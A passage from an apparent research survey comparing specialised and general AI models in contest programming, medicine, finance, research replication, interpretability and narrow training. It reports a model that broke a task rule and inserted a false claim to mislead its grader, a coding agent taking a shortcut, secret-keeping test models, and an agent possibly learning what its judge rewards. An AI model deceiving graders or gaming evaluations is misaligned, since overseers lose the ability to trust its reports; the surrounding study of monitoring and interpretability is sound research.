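| General starting model, one attempt | 130 | 273 |
| After training on worked solutions, one attempt | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning, one attempt | 291 | not done |
| With five rounds of GenCorrect | 468 | 502 |

Training on worked solutions more than doubled the small model's score but raised the large model's by only about 11%. Specialisation apparently adds less when the starting model is already good. The trained small model, Nano-CC, scored slightly higher on this test than the large model did without the training, but not on the other two contest benchmarks that NVIDIA used.

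For the large model, repeated attempts with feedback raised the score far more than the specialised training did. Some of that gain would probably have come without specialised training, since the untrained small model's score rose from 130 to 272 when it could make 200 attempts and keep the best result on each subtask. Ficek and colleagues did not run the untrained models through GenCorrect, so the effects of training and repeated attempts are hard to separate.

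They then adapted Ultra-CC for the 2026 olympiad by retraining it on solutions written by a stronger general model, GLM-5.2, and raising the number of programs in the last round to 1,000. They also stored its weights at lower precision, which made it less accurate on each attempt but 3.7 times as fast. The system took the contest in August on up to 760 NVIDIA chips, without internet access and under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants. It scored 535.4. The human champion, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). No AI system had previously outscored every human contestant on an olympiad problem set.

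The changes made for this contest seem to have mattered little. When NVIDIA ran the standard five-round procedure on the same problems after the contest, it averaged 521.72 over five runs, with a best of 545.8.

With a single attempt at the 2025 problems, the specialised Ultra-CC earned 59.4% of the points, or 52.8% at the lower precision used in the contest, while GLM-5.2, the general model it had learned from, earned 66.0%. Ultra-CC won by making many fast attempts and learning from the scores. GLM-5.2 might have done as well or better with the same procedure, but NVIDIA did not test this, and its comparisons also leave out the closed frontier models. The result is strong evidence that a specialised system can beat the best people at a clearly scored task, but much weaker evidence that specialised training beats general training.

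### Clinical tools

In medicine, the comparisons are between finished products. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They tested three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, against two tools that doctors use to look up medical evidence, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better than the specialised tools in all three parts of the test.

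EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini answered 97.4% of 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam correctly, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate, both specialised clinical tools. The gap was wider on HealthBench, a set of open-ended medical conversations, where GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini and Claude 77% to 79%, and the clinical tools 61% to 63%.

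Both benchmarks are public, and the study's peer reviewers objected that the general models could have seen the answers in training. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the researchers responded by adding 100 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Three physicians graded each answer without knowing which system had written it, and they also preferred the general models. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, found this the most convincing part of the study, but pointed out that grades for overall quality favour models that write fluently.

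OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. It said it had refused their request to use its system in a competing product. Oermann told Spichak that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the journal required.

We cannot tell from the study whether medical training helped or hurt, because neither company has published its tool's base model, architecture or training. Spichak describes OpenEvidence as a language model trained on medical literature, and Developments Today's *General-purpose AI outscored specialized clinical tools* calls both products proprietary. If the clinical tools run on older or smaller models than GPT-5.2, that alone could explain why they scored lower.

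A second study soon found the opposite. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialties. The general models could search the web and, except for Gemini, were newer than those in the NYU study.

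Feng and colleagues scored each system by its win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close to zero, and GPT-5.5 scored −21.1. Many comparisons were ties. Against GPT-5.5, for example, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate 45.0% of the time and less accurate 14.7% of the time, and saw no difference in the rest. OpenEvidence did best on the quality of its sources, with a win difference of 38.8 points.

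OpenEvidence ran the survey for this study and emailed the 12,000 physicians from whom the 149 participants came, though none of the authors works for the company. OpenEvidence still led among physicians who did not already use its product, but by a smaller margin.

The results may conflict partly because each kind of system won on questions from its own users. The NYU team's 100 questions came from a hospital version of ChatGPT, and doctors may ask a chatbot different things from what they ask a reference tool. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also came first on HealthBench questions in the study by Feng and colleagues, after losing badly on HealthBench at NYU. The grading probably mattered too. At NYU, AI models scored the HealthBench answers, whereas Feng and colleagues had specialists choose between two answers. OpenEvidence may also have improved between the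 tests, but outsiders would find that hard to check because the version Feng and colleagues used had no number.

Smaller studies mostly favour general models. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, published in July 2026, doctors at several hospitals rated ChatGPT-5 Thinking above OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, which is a certified medical device in the European Union. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones. The paper warns against concluding that medical training does not work, since the models also differed in age, size and overall ability.

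MedGemma, the one medical model that often came second in the HIV study, allows a fairer comparison because Google derived it from its general Gemma 3 models, which include counterparts of the same size. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma outperformed much larger general models on medical images, although larger models often did better overall. The smallest MedGemma cost about one five-hundredth as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison. MedGemma also kept most of its general ability, doing only slightly worse on general tests than the Gemma models of its own size.

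### Sorting financial documents

The clearest win for a specialised model comes from finance. On June 30, 2026, the hedge fund Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab announced that they had trained an open-weight model to beat leading general models at judging financial documents. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six tasks from investors' daily work, including deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signals a change in interest rates, and where the standard text at the end of an email begins. All six involve filtering what investors read, a much smaller job than analysing an investment.

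The general models were right only about half the time when given a plain description of each task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions, which told the models, for example, to separate relevant and interesting articles from relevant but dull ones, such as a report of a small company's share offering. This raised accuracy to the mid-70s percent, and automatic methods for improving the instructions did not raise it further. The best general model, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies as GPT-5.5, reached 78.2%.

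The specialist started from Qwen3-235B, a general model that scored 44.8% before training. Reinforcement learning on documents that people had labelled raised its score to 73.5% with a standard method and 84.7% after several refinements. The refined model made about 30% fewer mistakes than GPT-5.5, at less than a thirteenth of the cost per task. Removing any one of three refinements lowered accuracy to between 72% and 75%, below the best general model.

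Bridgewater's result also depended on good labels. The firm first bought labels from outside vendors who were not experts, and models trained on them did poorly because many were wrong. The researchers then trained a model on those labels, and the firm's investors relabelled only the documents where the model still disagreed with the label. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Bridgewater's own version of the report, credits the result to these private judgements rather than to public financial text.

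Bridgewater's AI group ran the test on its own tasks, and its own investors decided which answers were right. The group used Tinker, a training service made by Thinking Machines Lab, so both companies had an interest in the result. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that the figures come from an internal evaluation.

Even if the result is accurate, it mainly shows that the labels were valuable. Qwen learned from the investors' decisions, while the general models had only written instructions, and much of what the investors knew was hard to put into words. Bridgewater did not report training a frontier model on the same labels. NVIDIA's experience with its two models suggests that a stronger starting model trained on the same labels would have performed better, though perhaps only slightly.

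### How long the specialists stayed ahead

In programming and mathematics, specialists often had large leads but lost them quickly. AlphaCode 2, a programming system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, wrote up to a million candidate programs per problem and did better than 85% of CodeForces competitors. About a year later, o1 reached the 89th percentile using general methods. OpenAI's specialist system, o1-ioi, was 541 rating points ahead of o1, but its lead over the company's general models lasted at most about five months, from the September 2024 olympiad to the February 2025 report. Developers of such specialists may therefore have to fund a replacement within a year.

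General models were well placed to catch up with specialised systems in programming and mathematics contests. Past contest problems are public, a computer can check the answers, and AI companies already wanted their general models to be good at both subjects. The companies were therefore training these models for the same tasks as the specialised systems anyway, with far larger budgets.

Bridgewater's lead was smaller, at 6.5 percentage points, but it may last longer because general models can't learn the investors' preferences from public text, and newer ones were improving slowly on these tasks. GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 but was only marginally more accurate. But the comparison predates GPT-6 Astra, so the lead may already have shrunk. It is unclear whether specialised medical models have a lead, except on medical images and among models that are cheap to run.

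NVIDIA's specialised system complicates the pattern because it set a record in 2026, the year after general models had taken sixth place. NVIDIA started from a general model well behind the best available and made up the difference with training, software and a great many chips. Specialisation may be most useful to developers who, like NVIDIA, have a task they can score but no access to the strongest general model.

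In alignment research, training a known fault out of a small model resembles a programming contest, because public benchmarks score the result, and general models are already good at it. Choosing which questions are worth studying is closer to what Bridgewater's investors do. Experienced researchers often can't fully explain such choices, and AI companies hold private records of many of them. A model trained on those records might keep a lead over general models for some time if the researchers chose well, but finding out whether they did takes longer than finding out whether an investor wanted to read an article.

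## Research assistants that were built for the purpose

In August 2026 the AI company Inherent presented Faraday, an agent trained to reproduce results from published research papers. It did this better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, although it started from a model with only 27 billion parameters. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Faraday is the best example so far of a purpose-built research assistant that beats general models, but it relies on general models at almost every step.

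### How Inherent trained Faraday

Reproducing a result takes judgement, because papers leave out many details of how an experiment was run and anyone who repeats it has to fill the gaps. Falck and colleagues built a set of reproduction tasks called Replica. The agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out, along with the figure's caption, and has to regenerate the figure by running experiments. It has an hour, a seventh of an H200 chip and access to the internet, but it may not download the original paper or use code derived from it. Some of the original experiments needed far more computing power than this, so the agent also has to decide how to shrink an experiment without losing what it was meant to test.

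Replica has 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. Faraday trained on 242 of the tasks, all from machine-learning papers published between 1990 and 2026. The other 68, which the researchers kept for testing, come from papers that apply AI to sciences such as chemistry and weather forecasting.

Reproductions are hard to score because a good one need not look exactly like the original figure. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric for each task, which Faraday never saw. Claude was not shown the missing figure, so that the rubric would focus on the paper's claim and ignore details such as the range of the axes. GPT-5.5 then had ten minutes to judge the work by examining the agent's code, the record of its work and the original figure, and it could rerun the code. It scored five things from 0 to 1: the likeness of the figure, the support for the paper's claim, the faithfulness of the experiment, the use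 of computing time and the agent's honesty. The agent's final score was the average of the five.

Falck and colleagues started from Qwen3.6-27B, a general model whose weights anyone can download. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each task. A single score for up to an hour's work gives little information about which decisions mattered, so the judge also divided the credit among the agent's individual steps. When the researchers removed this step-level credit late in training, performance collapsed after about 50 more rounds.

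Faraday plans experiments and interprets results, but its instructions forbid it to write code, so it hands the programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex ran on GPT-5.4 mini for more than half of the training, and on GPT-5.5, a more expensive model, for the rest and for the final tests.

### What the training achieved

Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the held-out science tasks. The second figure is more informative, because Faraday had practised on the machine-learning tasks. Coming first on 60% of tasks is still a clear lead, since three equally good agents would each come first about a third of the time. But the margins were modest. Faraday's average score on the held-out tasks was 6% better than Claude's and 8% better than GPT-5.5's.

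The best evidence that the training worked is that it moved Qwen3.6-27B from last place in the study to first. The untrained model used the same scaffold and could also call on GPT-5.5 for coding. By contrast, GPT-5.5 scored barely higher after Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote its instructions over 24 rounds using the judge's feedback.

Faraday's largest wins suggest what it had learned. One paper tests whether an agent can apply skills learned through exploration to new tasks. Faraday ran the exploration and then tested the resulting skills. Claude's best attempt supplied a ready-made library of skills, so it never tested the paper's claim. In another task, a small neural network failed to learn a timing pattern, and the coding agent began to set the network up by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. Falck and colleagues chose these for their large margins, so the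 examples don't show how common such differences are. But they involve the kind of judgement that general agents lacked in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, where the agents did the engineering well and chose their experiments badly.

It is less clear that human experts would prefer Faraday's work. Eleven researchers ranked attempts by the three agents without knowing which was which, and they put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings. But the study included only cases where the AI judge had already scored Faraday's attempt at least 0.2 points above both rivals, so it cannot show which agent people would prefer on average. In a separate study of tasks on which two AI judges disagreed, the rubric judge's rankings had a correlation of only 0.19 with those of human experts, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation among the experts themselves was also low, at 0.30.

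Faraday trained against GPT-5.5, the same judge that scored the final tests, so it may have learned what GPT-5.5 rewards as well as what makes a good experiment. The competition could also have been stronger. The researchers used Claude Opus 5 to label moments of progress in some of Faraday's runs, but they did not compare Faraday with it.

Three smaller tests agree with the main result, with the same uncertainty about the judge. Faraday beat Claude on five of eight full-scale reproductions, which allowed up to eight hours and eight powerful chips. Falck and colleagues also had Claude invent 20 variations on published experiments, some with a different dataset and some with a different claim, so that remembering the paper would help less. Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of them. Finally, researchers who had written four of the original papers looked at Faraday's versions of their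 figures. They praised some of its ideas, but found one of its simplified problems too easy and some of its code needlessly complicated.

### How much of Faraday is specialised

General models supplied most of what Faraday needed. Qwen could already read papers and use a computer, and GPT-5.5 wrote the code. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro prepared the tasks, Claude wrote the rubrics, and GPT-5.5 did the grading. When Falck and colleagues trained Qwen on the same tasks without a coding agent, it did consistently worse, even with twice as much time per task, and the training collapsed after about 300 rounds.

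Inherent added judgement about experiments, such as what to investigate, what to cut and when a result is good enough. This skill seems to be fairly separate from programming. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 to a version of Faraday that had only worked with GPT-5.4 mini, its scores rose without further training. A developer might therefore train a system like Faraday once and keep it for a while as coding models improve.

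We don't know how much of the advantage came from using a small specialist for this job. Claude and GPT-5.5 competed as ordinary coding agents, so neither was tested in Faraday's role of directing a second agent. Inherent also did not train a frontier model on the same 242 tasks. Falck and colleagues expect a starting model ten times larger to be a much stronger foundation, which suggests that Faraday's small size limited what it could do.

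Like a general model post-trained for coding, Faraday is specialised but still has broad abilities. The complete system also includes GPT-5.5 and an internet connection. Falck and colleagues see a safety benefit in having a weaker model, whose reasoning people can read, oversee a stronger one. That benefit depends on the weaker model noticing when the stronger one misbehaves. Faraday caught the coding agent taking a shortcut, but Replica does not test whether Faraday would notice a coding agent trying to deceive it.

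### Models that read other models

Specialised models have also done well in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers want to know what they represent. General-purpose models were not very good at working this out at first. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that in the 2023 experiment, even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations of GPT-2's neurons than people did.

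The research group Transluce improved on this by training models for the job. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, had the general model GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions of each of 2,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They kept the best description of each neuron and trained GPT-4o-mini to produce descriptions like it. A second model scored the descriptions much as in OpenAI's experiment, by the correlation between predicted and real responses. The trained model averaged 0.61 on 100 neurons, writing 25 drafts for each, compared with 0.55 for a human expert, one of the researchers, who wrote about three.

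The scoring model had been trained on machine-written descriptions, which might have biased it towards the machine's descriptions. A general model used as the scorer gave both lower scores, 0.38 and 0.34, but ranked them in the same order. The trained model had a limited advantage over the untrained GPT-4o-mini, which could match it by writing three times as many descriptions and keeping the best. Choi and colleagues then trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the results, and this much smaller specialist model scored slightly higher still.

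Earlier purpose-built models worked from examples of text that made a neuron respond. Later ones take the activations as input. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) inserted activation patterns into Llama-3.1-8B as if they were words and trained the model to say what kind of text produces each one. Its descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to reference descriptions. Without this training, the same model scored 40, even when the researchers counted only the best of its five attempts.

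A larger model did not help. Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B the same task, and it scored 74 at best when describing the smaller model's internals. On complete activations, a kind of input neither model had trained on, the small model's descriptions were much better predictors, at about 50 against the larger model's 34. A model apparently interprets its own activations more easily than those of a different model, even a less capable one. General ability helps less here than in most research tasks, because ordinary training never requires a model to interpret another model's activations.

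Some variety in the specialised training helps. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained four general-purpose models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5) to answer any question about another model's activations. The training mixed several kinds of task, such as recovering nearby text and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. The full mixture gave the best results in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. Training the Qwen version took only ten hours on one chip.

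Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It also identified hidden instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. However, getting the model itself to finish a sentence such as "The secret is" worked better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests.

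Anthropic has used a related tool on its own frontier models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which starts as two copies of the model being studied. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activation more accurate, so researchers don't have to know the right description in advance.

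The tool helped Anthropic examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. In another test, AI agents that could use the tool were better at finding the cause of misbehaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Here a general-purpose agent ran the investigation and used the specialised tool, the reverse of the arrangement in Faraday.

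Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions frequently mention things that are not in the text the model was reading, though usually on the right subject. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across several words and check them by other means. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises the more basic doubt that such tools may sometimes draw on their own knowledge rather than the activations they are supposed to describe.

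More specialised training does not always fix these problems. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by changing the method, but found that training for longer could make the tools worse at some auditing tasks. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that developed blind spots for particular concepts after training on the activations of secret-keeping models, so they could miss what an auditor was looking for.

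These helpers do one step of an investigation, and all of them began as general models. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that this may be hard to avoid. If a model is best interpreted by something very similar to itself, the best interpreter of a frontier model will be another frontier model. Anthropic's describer for Claude Opus 4.6 started as a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, so its narrower job does not by itself make it safer than the original.

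### Training on scientific and alignment text

Galactica, which Ross Taylor and colleagues at Meta released in November 2022, came closer to narrow training. They trained it from scratch on about 106 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of scientific material, including papers, textbooks and encyclopedias. Its largest version had 120 billion parameters. When tested on recalling equations, it got 68.2% correct, compared with 49.0% for the GPT-3 of the time. It also beat two larger general models, OPT and BLOOM, on BIG-bench, a broad set of language tasks. Training mostly on science had therefore produced fairly broad abilities.

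Meta took down Galactica's public demonstration after three days because users had got it to write convincing scientific nonsense. The weights stayed available, but Galactica never became a common research tool. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks after the demonstration closed, and Meta trained its next major language model, Llama, mainly on general web text. Galactica's failure is weak evidence against training models on scientific text, since general models of the time also made things up. Galactica's errors were especially damaging because Meta had presented it in the demonstration as a source of scientific knowledge.

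Also in 2022, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues assembled a large collection of writing on alignment, including papers and forum posts. In *Researching Alignment Research*, they used it to map the field and trained a classifier that could find relevant papers they had missed. They hoped the collection would lead to tools for researchers. Volunteers later expanded it, and the chatbot on the website AISafety.info searches it before a general language model writes the answer. But the collection did not become the basis of a widely used alignment model. The field has written far too little to train a capable language model from scratch, so anyone building an alignment model from this text would have had to start with a general one. Kirchner later worked on the study of ten alignment failures, in which copies of Claude did the research.

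### Why AlphaFold is a poor guide

AlphaFold shows how well a system with narrow abilities and narrow training can do. A public database now holds its predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. But King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points out that people provide such a predictor's problem, input and output formats, training data and measure of success. A biologist still has to decide which protein is worth studying and what its shape might explain.

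To find out whether a model is honest, an alignment researcher must decide what would count as dishonesty, design a situation that might reveal it and consider other explanations for the result. AlphaFold could learn from many protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, but there is no comparable collection of advanced AI systems whose true intentions are known. A narrow predictor could still help with part of the work, such as flagging suspicious activations, if researchers could define the question and collect reliable examples.

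Narrow systems can sometimes choose experiments too. In 2009, King and colleagues described Adam, a robot they had built to study yeast genetics. Adam chose experiments that would distinguish between competing hypotheses about what genes do, ran those experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own in this way. Adam could do this because its designers had expressed the relevant biology and the possible hypotheses in formal logic, but alignment researchers cannot yet describe most of their problems so precisely. King also considers it an unsolved problem how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not give it.

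King offers two reasons why science should suit AI. A system working on one scientific problem can ignore unrelated subjects such as politics, and nature does not try to deceive the people who study it. Neither assumption is safe in alignment research. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a task in which Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had to write a program without macros, a programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to the program saying it had not. Descriptions of its activations suggested it was trying to mislead whoever graded the work. Investigators are more likely to suspect such a trick if they know how people cheat on tests and cover it up. An AI researcher without that knowledge might be safer, but it would probably miss more cases like this one.

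## Experiments on training narrow skills and on narrowing general models

Faraday, like most of the other purpose-built assistants, was a broad model given further training on a narrow task. There may be a technical reason to start with a broad model. Some narrow skills may be very hard to learn without practice at simpler ones, so training only on the narrow task may fail. A developer could instead train a broad model and cut it down afterwards, but this only works if the unwanted skills can be removed without losing the wanted ones. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tested both possibilities, mostly on small networks and artificial tasks.

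### Learning a hard task from its parts

The main test used parity, which is whether a group of bits (0s and 1s) contains an odd or even number of 1s. The bits 1, 0, 1 and 1 contain three 1s, so their parity is odd. Parity is difficult to learn gradually because changing any one bit in the group reverses the answer. If 16 bits matter and a network has found only 15 of them, it still does no better than guessing.

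Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on examples made of 64 random bits and four switches. Each switch corresponded to its own four bits, in fixed positions that the network had to discover. When one switch was on, the correct answer was the parity of its four bits. When all four were on, which was the composite task, the answer was the parity of all 16 bits. Of the 40 networks trained on an equal mixture of the four single-switch tasks and the composite task, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, and those typically needed no more than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within two billion examples.

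The number of possible groups of bits gives some idea why. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 bits from 64, but about 4.9 × 10^14 ways to choose 16, roughly 770 million times as many. Networks don't try the groups one at a time, so these numbers only illustrate the difficulty. But the composite answer is the parity of the four simple parities, so once a network can work those out, finding the composite answer is about as hard as one of the simple tasks.

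The effect of depth fits this explanation. A network with two hidden layers (stages of internal processing) can work out the simple parities in one layer and combine them in the next. Such networks learned the composite task much faster than networks with one hidden layer, even with about the same number of parameters. But the single-layer networks also benefited from the mixture, so combining earlier results can't be the whole explanation.

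Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is "fairly contrived" and that real tasks may not show such strong effects. They point out that a self-driving car does not need to train on a broad collection of text. The experiment also does not show that narrow skills need general-purpose training, because every simple task in the mixture was a prerequisite of the composite one. Training on the prerequisites of research would be broader than training on research alone, but it might still leave out most of the internet.

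### The prerequisites of research

Research combines reading, coding, statistics, planning and judgement. To find out whether a new training method makes a model more honest, for example, a researcher has to read about earlier methods, program a test, work out how many runs would rule out chance, decide which experiments to do first, and judge what the results mean. Each of these skills depends on simpler ones. Statistics requires arithmetic, and reading research papers requires ordinary language and a lot of background knowledge that the papers don't explain.

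No experiment has shown that research skills build on one another as the parities did. If they do, training a model only on finished alignment papers would be like training it on the composite task alone. Learning the component skills also doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them. Thirteen of the 40 networks trained on the mixture never learned the composite task, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had most of the component skills but still did research badly.

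A shortage of material makes narrow training harder still. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few examples of the kind of work developers want and few experts who can give feedback. Starting from a general model, as Faraday's developers did, reduces the specialist material needed. But post-training depends on reliable judgements of quality, so the shortage of experts affects it too.

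The shortage is worse for research that consists of argument than for experimental research. Developers can make more training tasks for experimental work, as Inherent did for Faraday, but it is less clear how they would do this for arguments. Carlsmith points out that the main way to check an argument is to think about it, and that experts disagree about which existing work is good.

Carlsmith also notes that AI is usually much better at a task when developers have built suitable scaffolds and interfaces for it and worked out the problems in training. A narrow AI researcher might therefore perform poorly because nobody had done this work, even if neural networks were capable of the job.

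### Whether abilities rise together

General-purpose models tend to improve at many things at once, and in TasteVal they also improved at choosing experiments. Research ability may depend on general ability, or the two may rise together only because AI companies often make new models larger and train them on more material of every kind. A better test of whether one ability depends on another is to leave one subject out of a model's training and see which other abilities change.

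Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, did this with two million children's stories sorted by topic. They measured a model's skill at a topic by finding the point in an ordinary model's training when it predicted stories on that topic equally well. A model trained without stories about deadlines predicted them as well as the ordinary model did 65% of the way through its training, so it must have learned much of what it needed from other stories.

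Roland and colleagues repeated the test with web text, computer code and scientific papers, on models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At larger sizes, models that had not trained on a subject fell further behind on it but kept up on the material they had trained on. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn how language works in general, which almost any text can teach, while larger models learn more of the details that appear only in a subject's own texts.

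They also think that training on several specialist subjects together helped their models somewhat with each one, so learning seems to transfer between fields. But a developer can apparently still train a model that is good at most things and poor at virology, and this may become easier as models grow. The test measured how well models predicted text, however, so it does not show whether a skill such as planning could be separated from a model's other abilities as cleanly as a subject.

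### Cutting down a finished model

A developer who needs broad training to produce a good researcher might still try to remove the dangerous abilities afterwards. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons that could be deleted, but ordinary training does not reward a network for keeping its skills separate. A network may also have to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so that each neuron helps represent several. Researchers call this the superposition hypothesis.

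Michaud and colleagues found such mixing in parity networks that had learned two separate families of tasks. They tried to keep one family and remove the other by pruning, which here meant deleting the neurons whose removal least changed the error on the wanted task. Even after they had pruned as much as the wanted task allowed, a little more training could often bring back some of the unwanted skill, though the amount varied greatly between networks.

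They got better results by training the networks with a sparsity penalty before pruning. The penalty treats each neuron's weights as a group. It measures the size of the group by squaring the weights, adding the squares and taking the square root, and then adds up the sizes for all the neurons:

training objective = error on the wanted task + λ × (sum of the sizes of all the groups)

Training minimizes this total, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. A neuron that does little for the wanted task adds to the penalty but barely reduces the error, so training shrinks all of its weights towards zero. Afterwards, the researchers could delete more neurons without harming the wanted task, and they could not recover the unwanted task no matter how many neurons they kept.

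Distillation is another way to make a small, specialised network. A small "student" network learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each possible answer. Michaud and colleagues compared distillation with pruning on a simple image task, recognising handwritten even digits. Pruning reached the required 97% accuracy with fewer examples, and it could do so in networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which the other methods could not do consistently.

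In the language model experiments, the narrow task was predicting Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model from Meta, and then trained it further on Python to recover the performance lost in pruning. For a given model size, this needed much less data than training a new model from scratch or distilling one from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The sparsity penalty was less useful here. It made the model easier to prune but slightly worse at Python, and simple pruning followed by more training was more efficient overall.

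In one run, the researchers deleted half of the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. After 5,365 steps of further training, the model predicted Python as well as the original, with an error of about 1.3 nats (a unit of prediction error, where lower is better). A model with the same number of parts deleted at random reached 1.301 nats. Choosing the parts carefully had helped at first, but the advantage disappeared with training. This suggests that Llama's knowledge of Python was not located in one set of neurons that the method could find.

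Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned models only on Python. Their method may be a way to make a small coding model with little compute, but we don't know what other abilities the models lost, which is what would matter for safety. They also used a fairly simple pruning method, and a better one might separate skills more cleanly.

How far this approach can go depends on what makes general models capable, which the researchers leave as an open question. A general model may be a large collection of mechanisms, each suited to particular tasks. If so, a developer should in principle be able to copy the mechanisms needed for research into a smaller model. But if most of the model's ability comes from a single, general way of reasoning, an equally strong narrow system may be hard to build.

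### Leaving subjects out of pretraining

Developers have had more success with preventing a model from learning a subject in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to biology that might help someone make a weapon. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A program searched the training documents for suspicious terms, and the strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two, or 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version had a small language model check some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power used for training.

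The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing subject. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas people had undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either. An attacker could train for longer but would first need good material, and the researchers note that a similar but fairly harmless dataset and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to make.

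Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. A model trained with whole-document filtering matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology and about as well in other subjects.

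Filtering out a subject did not make the models harder to control. When Rathi and Radford trained them to decline medical questions, the model that had never seen medical tokens declined them about twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered other questions. The filtered models were worse at telling branches of medicine apart, so a developer might find it hard to set different rules for each branch.

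Filters also miss some of what they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 was trained on English documents but learned some French from short passages quoted in them. More capable models may need even less text to learn something their developers wanted to leave out.

Some researchers deal with missed material by giving the unwanted subject its own part of the network. Only that part learns from text labelled as belonging to the subject, and the developer deletes it after training. Once the part has begun to specialise, it also tends to absorb unlabelled text on the subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology as the unwanted subject, using a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. After the biology part was removed, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary model. That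 was as many as a model needed after strict data filtering, and seven times as many as one needed after a standard method of removing knowledge from a finished model. Giving biology its own part slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

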